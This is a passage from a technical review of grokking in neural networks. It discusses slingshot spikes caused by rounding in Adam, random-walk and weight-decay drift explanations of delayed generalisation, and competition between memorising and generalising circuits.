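which is at right angles to w. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113, by gradient descent without weight decay, reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations and never went through a period of overfitting. On addition, a feed-forward network generalised sooner with ⊥Grad than with the best value of weight decay that Prieto and colleagues found.

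This suggests that generalisation is delayed because the network's updates enlarge its logits when they could be improving its solution. Weight decay opposes this growth only once the logits are so large that enlarging them further would add more to the weight penalty than it would take off the training loss. However, a small step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm, so ⊥Grad is close to training at a fixed norm, which Lyle and colleagues also found to produce fast generalisation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the delay comes from wasted updates or from the larger norm they create.

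### From rounding to spikes

Prieto and colleagues left open whether softmax collapse causes slingshots, but Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint that it might. Slingshots were common in their two-layer transformers and absent from many of their one-layer ones, but lowering the precision of the loss calculation could induce them in a one-layer network. Two papers from 2026 explain how rounding could cause slingshots.

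The first part of the explanation is that Adam's denominator shrinks when nearly all training examples have collapsed. The gradients that reach the weights then almost vanish, so Adam's running average of squared gradients loses a fixed share at each step. With Thilak and colleagues' setting, the share is 2%, so the square root of the average halves about every 69 steps until the denominator is little more than epsilon. Adam then multiplies gradients by up to 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. If the margin of some example now falls below the threshold, its gradient abruptly returns at full size, and the denominator is far too small for it.

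Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, calculate the resulting step. Before the spike, the average gradient in their network was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the returning gradient was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's average of gradients keeps 90% of its old value and its average of squares keeps 95%, so the two averages become

- 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸;
- 0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.2 × 10⁻⁷)², whose square root is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

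Adding epsilon to the second and dividing gives a step of about 0.0004. In the real network, updates to the last layer did cluster around +0.0004 and −0.0004 at the spike, after averaging about 0.00001 before it. Adam routinely takes steps of that size early in training, but here many weights moved by the same amount at once, and the network's predictions became almost random.

Slingshots probably do not require the slow average, because Thilak and colleagues still saw them on a synthetic dataset after switching off both of Adam's running averages. Even without the averages, a small step grows to nearly the size of the learning rate when the gradient rises from well below epsilon to well above it.

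The second part of the explanation is why the gradient returns. Normally an example's gradients on the logits add up to zero, so the average of the last layer's weight vectors (there is one for each answer) stays where it is. After collapse, only the gradients on the wrong answers remain. Liu, Cao and colleagues show that these push the average weight vector away from the average feature vector, and that the displaced weights then push the features the opposite way. Under simplifying assumptions about the geometry of a well-fitted network, both grow by a factor of

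1 + ηr/√K

per step, where η is the learning rate, r the probability left on wrong answers and K the number of answers. Examples with smaller margins move faster, so the examples of each answer spread out until some of them cross back over the threshold.

The formula applies to plain gradient descent, but it helps explain why Adam matters. With r = 6 × 10⁻⁸, K = 97 and a learning rate of 0.001, growth by a factor of e would take more than 100 billion steps, compared with about 1,600 at Adam's maximum effective rate of 100,000. Liu, Cao and colleagues checked this by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent when the training loss reached exact zero and setting the learning rate to 100,000. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as under Adam, but the network then diverged permanently because plain gradient descent has no denominator to shrink later steps.

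Their main evidence is that two changes to the arithmetic each removed the spikes. One was calculating the loss in 64-bit precision while leaving the weights in 32-bit. The other was subtracting the average gradient across the logits, which restores the sum of zero. Rounding was therefore a cause of the spikes in these networks.

Liu, Cao and colleagues also object to the curvature account on theoretical grounds, because under cross-entropy the loss surface flattens as the fit becomes perfect. This objection is weaker than they suggest, because they compare the curvature with the limit for plain gradient descent, 2/μ, which is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Thilak and colleagues' limit for Adam is 100 million times lower, and the curvature of a fairly flat surface could still exceed it. A test on a narrow network is more convincing. The network's loss oscillated early in training and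 spiked late. With 64-bit arithmetic, the late spikes vanished but the early oscillations remained, so curvature can cause instability but did not cause the late spikes. Both accounts predict the effect of epsilon, so the sweep by Thilak and colleagues cannot show which is correct.

### An accurate cross-entropy

Barron and colleagues remove the rounding error without using higher precision. Their version of cross-entropy passes e^(−m) to a standard function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for tiny x, instead of first adding e^(−m) to 1. It computes the gradient on the correct logit as minus the sum of the gradients on the other logits. These changes leave the loss mathematically the same, so this is a cleaner test than StableMax.

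They trained one-layer transformers on half of the possible additions modulo 31 for 10,000 epochs, with full batches and a weight decay of 1. The table shows the average test accuracy over three to five seeds.

| Loss calculation | Epsilon 10⁻⁸ | Epsilon 10⁻¹² | Epsilon 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Accurate, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
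| Average gradient subtracted, 32-bit | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

With the accurate loss and the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the spikes disappeared and all five networks grokked sooner than with the standard loss. The difference in final accuracy is less certain, because accuracy with the standard loss varied by about five percentage points between seeds and kept dropping and recovering. Subtracting the average gradient also stops the spikes but works badly at small epsilons. It restores only a small part of the right answer's missing gradient, and the margin stalls.

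Barron and colleagues also explain why the default epsilon is an unlucky choice. With weight decay λ, a weight w comes to rest when Adam's step cancels the decay:

g/(|g| + ε) = −λw.

For small gradients this means |g| ≈ ελ|w|. Since the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), the margin settles near log(1/ε). For an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so the margin reaches the threshold before it can settle. For 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, just below the threshold. With the accurate loss, the measured margins for the three epsilons in the table were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, against predictions of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's step and the margin keeps rising, which fits the slingshots Thilak and colleagues saw at an epsilon of 10⁻⁷.

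### Whether grokking needs slingshots

Three claims are easy to confuse: that grokking requires slingshots, that slingshots are enough to produce grokking, and that slingshots are one way to keep the weights changing when nothing else does.

The first is false as a general claim. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers grokked with weight decay or other regularisation and had no slingshots. As Thilak and colleagues raised weight decay from 0 to 1, the slingshots disappeared and the network generalised quickly. They also fixed the length of the last layer's weights and inputs without using weight decay. At a suitable setting, the network then generalised late on division with no instability.

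Thilak and colleagues limited their claim to training without explicit regularisation. Even there, the evidence is against it. StableMax should prevent the rounding that sets off slingshots, and networks trained with it grokked without weight decay. ⊥Grad led to generalisation even with gradient descent, which does not produce slingshots. Apart from the epsilon sweep, Thilak and colleagues' strongest evidence for their claim is a transformer trained on division with momentum gradient descent for 1.5 million steps. It had no slingshots and did not generalise at any of three learning rates. But Prieto and colleagues found a different obstacle for plain gradient descent. Late in training, many of its updates are too small to change the 32-bit weights they are added to.

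Slingshots are not sufficient for generalisation either. Barron and colleagues trained two-layer feed-forward networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, test accuracy had reached 61% when the margin hit the threshold at around step 1,250, and a single spike then cut it to 23%. With the accurate loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%. On a³ + b, the spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%. Some of the image networks that Thilak and colleagues trained also reached their best test accuracy before the first slingshot, although most reached it afterwards.

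The third claim has better support. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' transformer, trained on division without weight decay, test accuracy rose a step at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. This fits the finding that features change mostly around the spikes. Softmax collapse stops the network from learning, and the spike temporarily restores the missing gradients, so a slingshot partly repairs damage done by the same rounding error. Prieto and colleagues had guessed that slingshots might help this way. If so, computing the loss accurately should make them unnecessary. The cleanest test would be to train Thilak and colleagues' transformer with an accurate loss and compare how long generalisation is delayed.

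When weight decay is present, the evidence is mixed. Notsawo and colleagues used gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, on transformers that had slingshots despite weight decay. The spikes shrank, and the networks still generalised, but later. Barron and colleagues removed the spikes with the accurate loss, and their networks grokked sooner. Their intervention is more precise, because it changes only the rounding, whereas clipping can also slow useful updates. Their transformer also differed in having no layer normalisation. They suggest that spikes can look helpful in networks with layer normalisation before the output layer and no weight decay. In such networks, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits, which lowers the effective learning rate. That would be the reverse of the change that Lyle and colleagues consider helpful. The experiments with the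 accurate loss do not test Barron and colleagues' suggestion.

Slingshots move the weights, but that alone doesn't explain why a network would end up with a solution that generalises. Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that repeated spikes may move the network to flatter regions of the loss surface, where solutions generalise better. Thilak and colleagues attribute the generalisation to the limit on the norm's growth and the feature learning that follows. They add that controlling the norm may be the most important factor, and that there are probably more efficient ways to do that than using an unstable optimiser.

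## Random walks and steady drift among solutions

Slingshots move the weights in occasional large jumps. Minibatch noise also moves them, randomly and by small amounts, at every step. In a January 2022 blog post, Millidge suggested that this noise could explain grokking. In a later group of theorems, the movement comes from weight decay instead and is a steady drift.

### A walk through the zero-loss set

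Millidge compares the weight settings that give a neural network zero training loss to the solutions of a system of linear equations. When such a system has more unknowns than equations, it has infinitely many solutions, which form a flat surface. He expects something similar of neural networks as they grow. With too few weights, no setting fits all the training data, and with just enough, one does. With somewhat more, the solutions form scattered islands, and a network that lands on a bad island stays there because noise cannot carry it across the high loss in between. With many more weights, the islands merge into one connected set.

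Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on minibatches, reaches this connected set near its starting point, at a more or less random place. Most solutions in the set generalise badly, so the network probably overfits at first. Minibatch noise then moves the weights around within the set and, if training continues for long enough, into a region that generalises. On this account, the delay is the time the weights take to reach such a region.

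Millidge labelled the post as mostly speculative intuition outside his speciality, and it reports no experiments. Later work can be used to check his idea of islands, on which networks would overfit permanently. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. The smallest could not learn the task. Larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set, and only still larger ones grokked. There was no range of sizes between those that generalised without delay and those that grokked at which networks overfit permanently.

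Millidge also interprets the walk statistically, treating SGD as a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which samples from a probability distribution by taking random steps through it. The distribution here is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each weight setting given the training data. If all settings were equally probable beforehand, the posterior is uniform over the zero-loss set.

Weight decay changes those prior probabilities. It corresponds to a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and stronger decay makes the curve narrower. If generalising solutions lie near zero, a narrower curve shrinks the region the walk has to search. Millidge uses this to explain why Power and colleagues got better results from decay towards zero than from decay towards the starting weights.

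He concedes that it doesn't explain why small weights should generalise. He tentatively suggests an analogy with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. There are exponentially more long programs than short ones, so most programs that fit some data by accident are long. Likewise, if W weights can each be as large as M, the volume of possible settings grows as M^W, and most settings that fit the training data by accident have large weights.

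### Why the walk would stay where it generalises

In 2023 Millidge pointed out a gap in his own argument and offered two ways to fix it. A random walk that can enter a generalising region can also leave it, yet networks that have grokked rarely go back to overfitting while their training data stay the same.

One explanation is that noise makes the weights drift towards solutions with low curvature. A noisy step moves the weights slightly off the set of zero-loss solutions, and later steps pull them back. Where the loss rises steeply, the correction is larger and the weights end up further from where they started, so they are more likely to leave steep regions than flat ones.

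The other fix does not require drift. An unbiased random walk spends time in each region in proportion to its volume. In high dimensions, flat regions have far more volume than steep ones, so the walk spends far more time in flat regions. Both fixes assume that solutions in flat regions generalise better.

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, makes the volume argument precise. Near a given solution, the volume of settings with loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^c for small ε, where c is the local learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means a larger volume of low-loss settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this theory to grokking. If two solutions have similar training loss, the posterior odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by roughly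 n^k to 1, where n is the number of training examples and k is the difference between the coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that solution is about a million times as probable. The paper derives the coefficients for shallow networks with quadratic activations and finds that measured values track the onset of generalisation.

This explains which solutions a sampler favours in the long run, but not how long it takes to reach them. SGD may also visit regions in different proportions than the sampler does. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that small networks trained on a synthetic dataset first moved faster than an ordinary random walk and later more slowly. They conclude that SGD settles into a distorted version of the posterior, in which regions that are hard to reach count for less. A network may therefore fail to reach a generalising region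 even if that region is large.

There is also a limit on how noisy such a sampler can be. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, study gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, whose strength they describe by a temperature T. They prove that at any time during training, the gap between training and test error is at most about

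√(L₀ / (TN)),

where L₀ is the average loss at the start and N the number of training examples (the full bound has a small extra term). Half of the division table modulo 97 has 4,656 equations, and a network that guesses evenly among 97 answers has a loss of 4.6. For the bound to permit a gap of 0.95, T must be below about 0.0011. With more noise than that, a network of this kind could not overfit badly in the first place, so it would have no plateau from which to grok.

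### Noise that vanishes with the error

Millidge's account needs noise on the zero-loss set, and a network with two weights shows why that is a problem. Let the output be uv times the input, and train it on one example with input 1 and answer y = 1, using the loss ½(uv − y)². The zero-loss set is the curve uv = 1. A training step with learning rate η changes u to u − η(uv − y)v and v to v − η(uv − y)u. Squaring and subtracting shows that the step multiplies the difference u² − v² by exactly

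1 − η²(uv − y)².

The curvature across the curve is u² + v², so among positive weights the flattest point is u = v = 1, where the difference is zero. Every small step taken while the error is nonzero moves the weights towards balance, as the first repair requires. But once the network fits the example, the error is zero and the weights stop moving. More examples don't help if the network fits them all, because every minibatch then has a gradient of zero.

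If we add a random +d or −d to the answer at every step, the error no longer disappears. The difference then shrinks by a share of at least η²d² per step on average, so balancing the weights takes on the order of 1/η² steps. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) analyses this label noise for a broad class of models and finds the same time scale. With noise of equal strength in all directions, the motion along the zero-loss set combines a random walk with a drift that depends on curvature. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) extends the analysis to minibatch noise and dropout, and finds that their effects near the zero-loss set differ in scale.

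In practice, minibatch noise never fully vanishes. Cross-entropy reaches zero only through rounding, weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and Adam can magnify small gradients. Dropout stays at full strength however good the fit, and Nanda and colleagues used it to produce grokking. Their result is probably the best evidence that noise can drive the transition, although dropout also penalises solutions that depend on a few neurons.

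### Heat and chemical reactions

Some physicists and mathematicians attribute the delay to this random walk. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the zero-loss set as a landscape of narrow ravines and wide valleys, in which a random walk tends to end up in the valleys because they have more room. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. If memorising and generalising cover similar distances, generalising should therefore take the square of the number of steps that memorising took. The paper compares this with the run on division, where the network memorised after about 10³ steps and generalised after about 10⁶.

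One run is weak evidence for the rule, and other results from the same experimenters contradict it. On the permutation table, a smaller training set greatly lengthened the time to generalise but hardly changed the time to fit the training set. If the time to generalise scaled with the square of the time to fit, it would have hardly changed either.

*Generalization in Learning* (2026) uses the Eyring formula, which chemists use for reaction rates, to explain how the amount of training data affects the time to generalise. All points in the zero-loss set have the same loss, so only the difference in volume, or entropy, affects the rate. The time to generalise falls exponentially as the training set grows. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) reports an exponential relation in networks trained on addition modulo 139.

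The exponential form fits the data, but a simple count suggests that the search cannot be blind. Suppose memorising solutions answer unseen equations at chance level. With 120 possible answers, only one in 120 of these solutions would also fit a given extra equation. One percentage point of the permutation table is 144 equations, so removing that many from the training data would make the memorising region about 120^144 times as large. If search time were proportional to volume, the delay would grow by the same factor, but Power and colleagues measured an increase of only 40 to 50%. A random walk could produce so small an increase only if it explored a tiny part of the memorising region or if something guided it.

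Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose a different role for noise in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a network is trapped at a local minimum until noise pushes it over a barrier of higher loss. The noise acts like a temperature proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. The logarithm of the escape time should then rise linearly with B/η, as in the Arrhenius law of chemistry.

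They tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, which had to learn a strong pattern and a slightly weaker one. From random starting weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state with only one pattern, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. They then varied the learning rate tenfold with the batch size fixed at 64, and the times taken to escape this state closely fitted the predicted line (R² = 0.991).

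The experiment shows that noise can free a trapped network, but its relevance to grokking is doubtful. Ersoy and Wiesner had to put the network in the trap, whereas networks that learn arithmetic memorise from ordinary starting weights. In a version with 25 training examples, test error was well above training error during the plateau, but both fell when the network escaped, so it had not yet fitted its training set as well as it could. Changing the learning rate also changes the speed of every other process in training, so varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a better test. The fitted barrier was also 50 times as high as the lowest one Ersoy and Wiesner calculated, a difference they attribute to the number of dimensions.

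Other researchers dispute whether there is a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Rubin and colleagues proposed an entropy barrier, but that Zhang and colleagues found none and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

### Training without minibatch noise

One objection to all these accounts is that networks also grok in full-batch training, as both Nanda et al. and Varma et al. found. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also uses full-batch training, with a feed-forward network trained with Adam on addition modulo 31.

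Pracher and colleagues provide an even cleaner case, because their small networks had no minibatches, momentum or adaptive optimiser. Nothing in such a run is random once the experimenter has chosen the starting weights and the training set. In their example of grokking, the learning rate was 2.36 and the weight decay 0.000118, so decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e in about 3,600 steps. The network reached 90% accuracy on held-out equations after 8,300 steps.

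*The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes the delay to noise from the order of training examples. In its account, the useful part of the gradient slowly wears down the edge of the region that holds the network, until the noise can carry the weights across. The paper acknowledges that earlier work found grokking under full-batch gradient descent, where examples have no order.

The objection shows that grokking does not require minibatch noise, but noise could still shorten the delay or matter more in other settings. For instance, Power and colleagues' full-batch runs without weight decay generalised only when the training data included a large share of the table, so noise may partly substitute for weight decay in that setting.

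### The spread of waiting times

If the search is random, generalisation times should also vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. If each step has the same small chance of entering the generalising region, regardless of what happened before, the waiting time has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. With a mean of 10,000 steps, about 10% of networks should generalise within 1,000 steps and about 5% should need more than 30,000.

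Measured times to generalise vary much less than a memoryless search would produce. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran ten training configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to generalise was typically 8% of the mean. It was 18% in the most variable configuration, which was close to the settings where networks fail to grok in time. With a memoryless search, five runs would have a standard deviation of 8% of the mean or less fewer than once in 10,000 attempts, and 18% or less about once in 500.

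However, the time a random walk takes to reach its target is not always memoryless. For a walk along a line from a wall to a fixed point, the standard deviation of this time is 82% of the mean, which is still far too high. But in d dimensions, the time a walk takes to get a given distance from its start, in any direction, has a relative spread of √(2/(d + 2)). That is 8% for d = 310, and neural networks usually have many more parameters than that. A walk could therefore produce regular delays if the network generalised as soon as it had moved far enough from its first solution. The theory would then have to explain why almost every direction leads to generalisation, because the walk would no longer be a search for a rare region.

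*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) makes a similar comparison on parity tasks, in which a few input bits determine the answer. A blind search would be most likely to succeed at the start, but over many trials no network had an early lucky success. The experimenters also trained networks from the same starting weights on different random samples. The time to succeed depended strongly on the starting weights and varied little between samples. If sampling noise drove the search, one would expect the opposite.

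Results vary more between seeds in some tasks and settings. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports much more variation on a physics task, the Ising model of magnetism, than on modular addition. One of the ten seeds on the Ising task repeatedly failed to grok. Song and Ye found that some seeds generalised with no delay at sizes where others grokked, and that for division modulo 197 and 199 there was no size at which all ten seeds grokked. Small differences in the starting weights can cause such variation without a random walk when memorising and generalising take similar times. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derives a distribution of grokking times for simple models trained by gradient descent.

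*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also suggests directed movement. It treats the delay as the time until the weight norm has fallen far enough and the weight vector has turned through a large enough angle. Its formula was off by 17.7% on average on 26 runs not used for fitting, where the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites measurements of the path the weights follow during training on modular arithmetic, where a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance. Even a long random walk in many dimensions has about 61% of its variance along one direction, but the measured values were still 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of a random-walk model.

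### Steady drift under weight decay

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved what happens when the noise is absent and weight decay is very small. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) considers gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for tiny steps. For a training loss F and weight decay γ, the weights w follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − γw.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that F is smooth and that, without weight decay, the weights stay bounded. The second is that the points where training can come to rest form a smooth surface of local minima around the point the weights reach, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leads off this surface.

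As γ goes to zero, training then separates into two phases. Over any fixed length of time, the weights behave as if there were no weight decay and approach the surface. Over times of order 1/γ, they slide along it. Measured in the slow time s = γt, their motion approaches

dw/ds = −P(w)w,

where P(w) keeps only the part of w that points along the surface. Weight decay pulls straight towards zero, and the gradient of the loss cancels whatever part of that pull would spoil the fit. The remaining part reduces the norm as directly as the surface allows. The weights end up near points where no small movement along the surface would reduce the norm further, at least to first order.

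The network with uv = 1 can be worked through exactly. Start at u = 4 and v = 0 with γ = 0.001. The error shrinks to under 1% of its initial size within about 0.3 units of time, and the weights reach the curve near (4.01, 0.25). Under gradient flow, the difference u² − v² then decays as e^(−2γt):

| Time since reaching the curve | u | v | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
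| 1,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.0 |

The product uv stays within about 0.001 of 1 throughout. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first phase takes about 30 steps and the slide about 200,000.

In this example, weight decay and label noise move the weights to the same point, because the flattest point on the curve also has the smallest norm. They can still be distinguished by timing, since halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed under weight decay and quadruples it under label noise. In full-batch training, Pracher and colleagues found that the number of steps was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected under weight decay.

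The slide along uv = 1 does not improve the network, because the network's output depends only on the product uv. Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns optimisation and does not imply a lower test loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) gives an example with a different pair of weights, where the same drift can help. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), it first moves to about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves it along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), the correct rule. This is ridge regression with two weights, and it succeeds because the correct rule happens to have the smallest norm on that line.

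### From toy models to arithmetic

Boursier and colleagues tested the drift on a 20-by-20 table of rank 3, meaning that the table is a sum of three row-and-column patterns. They trained a model on half of the entries with a weight decay of 0.001. The training loss fell almost at once, but the model's table had too many large singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern. At around time 100, all but three of the singular values began to shrink, and by about 10,000 the model had recovered the true table. A network with 100 neurons trained on ten points of a simple curve behaved similarly, although its activation function has a kink, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

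Muşat's analysis comes closer to the usual grokking tasks. He proves a similar result for squared loss, then separates the first layer of a two-layer network from the second by assuming that the second is always the best one for the current features. In the limit of small weight decay, the first layer reduces

‖W₁‖² + the smallest ‖W₂‖² that fits the training set,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. The first layer thus improves its features because better features allow the second layer to fit the data with smaller weights. When Muşat simulated this process on modular addition, the network generalised after about 1,000 steps with the training loss at zero throughout, and its embeddings formed circles. Neither minibatch noise nor a remaining training error caused the change. The simulation is strong evidence that reducing the norm can produce the clock-face solution, at least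 when the second layer adapts much faster than the first.

The theorems are less secure where the drift ends. Muşat sets aside singular points, where the zero-loss set crosses itself or is otherwise not smooth, because a random path has no chance of hitting them. But the path under weight decay is not random. If the answer in the two-weight network were 0 instead of 1, the zero-loss set would consist of the lines u = 0 and v = 0, and the drift would lead to the point where they cross. Boursier and colleagues face the same difficulty with incomplete tables. Their proof excludes matrices of reduced rank, even though the drift leads towards them, and they leave this case open.

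Boursier and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover the most common experiment, in which a network is trained with cross-entropy on data it can fit perfectly. Without weight decay, the weights in this setting grow without limit, so they never reach a surface of minima. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers classification, but only for homogeneous networks with large initial weights.

Drift caused by weight decay can't explain the runs that grok without it. Boursier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay, but Kumar and colleagues' network learned a quadratic function late without any. Borkar (2025), in *A dynamic view of some anomalous phenomena in SGD*, offers a general reason for such a delay. If the loss depends strongly on some weights and weakly on others, the first group settles quickly and the second keeps changing much more slowly. He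 treats grokking as a plateau in the loss between these two phases, which is not the same as late generalisation after a near-perfect fit.

Even where weight decay clearly drives the movement, Boursier and colleagues can explain why generalisation improves only by noting that small norms often accompany good generalisation, and Lyu and colleagues' misgrokking example is an exception. Whether the drift helps depends on which solution fits the training set with the smallest weights.

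## Competition between a memorising and a more efficient generalising circuit

If weight decay moves a network towards the smallest weights that fit its training data, that still doesn't explain why those weights generalise. Varma and colleagues argue that, with enough training data, a generalising circuit can produce the same logits as a memorising one from smaller weights. A circuit is a mechanism that turns inputs into logits by one particular algorithm, such as adding on a clock face or recalling memorised equations. A network can contain both kinds of circuit at once, and its logits are then roughly the sum of theirs.

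They call this property efficiency. A circuit is more efficient than another if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce logits of the same size. In a network that has just memorised its training set, the push of cross-entropy towards larger logits and the pull of weight decay balance for the memorising circuit. The network can still reduce its total loss by shifting weight norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, and test accuracy rises as it does so. The account has three ingredients:

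1. Two families of circuits fit the training data, and only one of them generalises.
2. The generalising circuits are more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuits more slowly.

Efficiency explains the preference, slow learning explains the delay, and weight decay is the drive.

### Earlier versions of the idea

According to *Omnigrok*, Shah suggested in 2021 that generalising solutions reach a lower loss than overfitted ones, which gives training a signal to follow. In an appendix of speculations, Nanda and colleagues added that memorising becomes more complex as the training set grows but a rule does not, so with enough data the rule must be simpler. They also specify that the generalising solution has smaller weights at the same training loss. Matching the loss matters because any solution can have small weights if its loss is high.

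Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, describe a network as learning several patterns at different speeds. The chance that a pattern gets a training example right follows an S-shaped curve,

γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b))),

where γ is the pattern's ceiling, α its speed and b the time at which it is halfway there. A heuristic comes first, then an overfitting pattern, and finally a slow pattern that generalises. In division modulo 97, the heuristic was that 0 divided by anything is 0, which briefly lifted test accuracy above chance. Memorising then took accuracy on the other held-out equations below chance. Davies and colleagues suspect that this is because each answer occurs only once for a given divisor, so an answer memorised with that divisor is always wrong for the remaining equations.

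They also predicted that grokking would occur as networks get larger, as well as when they train for longer. Among transformers trained for 400,000 steps, those with wider embeddings generalised, while some narrower ones had only fitted the training set. Song and Ye later studied a similar task and found no network size at which overfitting was permanent, so the narrower networks may just have needed more training.

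In this model the network's preference for the slow pattern is an assumption. Varma and colleagues replace it with efficiency, which they can measure.

### The generalising circuit before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could define two progress measures to follow the generalising circuit through training. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves of those frequencies, so it is low when the generalising circuit can do the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only those frequencies, so it is low when the network can still rely on memorising.

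| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network had therefore built its generalising circuit before test loss dropped. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during clean-up, as expected if weight decay drove both. These results are strong evidence that the network does not find the rule by chance at the moment test performance jumps.

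A nearly finished generalising circuit may not help on unseen examples, because the memorising circuit contributes wrong answers there. Varma and colleagues roughly date the stages of one run, using the correct answer's logit to measure each circuit's strength. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The generalising circuit had overtaken the memorising one by step 1,500, test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Their measure tends to overestimate the generalising circuit, because the two circuits produce similar logits on training examples. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' logits rose while the total norm fell, so efficiency can change during training.

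*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network mechanisms, points out a practical limit of progress measures. Researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The measures can show in retrospect that a circuit was forming, but someone watching an unfinished run would not yet know which frequencies to track.

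### Sparse and dense subnetworks

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a similar change on a parity task. Each input had 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. At each stage, they removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest set that reproduced all of the network's predictions.

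The necessary set shrank by orders of magnitude when the network generalised. Its final size in five runs was 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons can compute the parity of three entries by checking each of the 2³ combinations separately, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six. They suspect the trained networks do something similar, but did not verify it. Shortly before the jump, the weights of the neurons that would remain in the set grew rapidly while those of most other neurons shrank, which cannot be seen from the norm of the whole network alone.

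Using few neurons does not by itself make a circuit efficient. Four neurons are enough for this task, but none of the runs found a four-neuron solution. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking when they penalised the absolute size of weights. They suspect this is because the penalty concentrates the computation in few neurons, whereas the clock-face method needs to spread it out.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the dense subnetwork can do more than memorise. Before grokking, test accuracy on modular addition matched the share of held-out equations that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training equation. On division, where the order matters, it was near zero.

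### A simulation with two circuits

To check that the three ingredients are enough for grokking, Varma and colleagues built a model in which each circuit is a fixed look-up table. Training changes only the strengths of the tables, g for the generalising one and m for the memorising one. There are 113 possible answers. On a training example, both tables support the right answer, so its logit is g + m and the training loss is

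log(1 + 112e^(−(g + m))).

On a test example, the generalising table gives g to the right answer and the memorising table gives m to a wrong one. The model therefore answers correctly only if g is greater than m.

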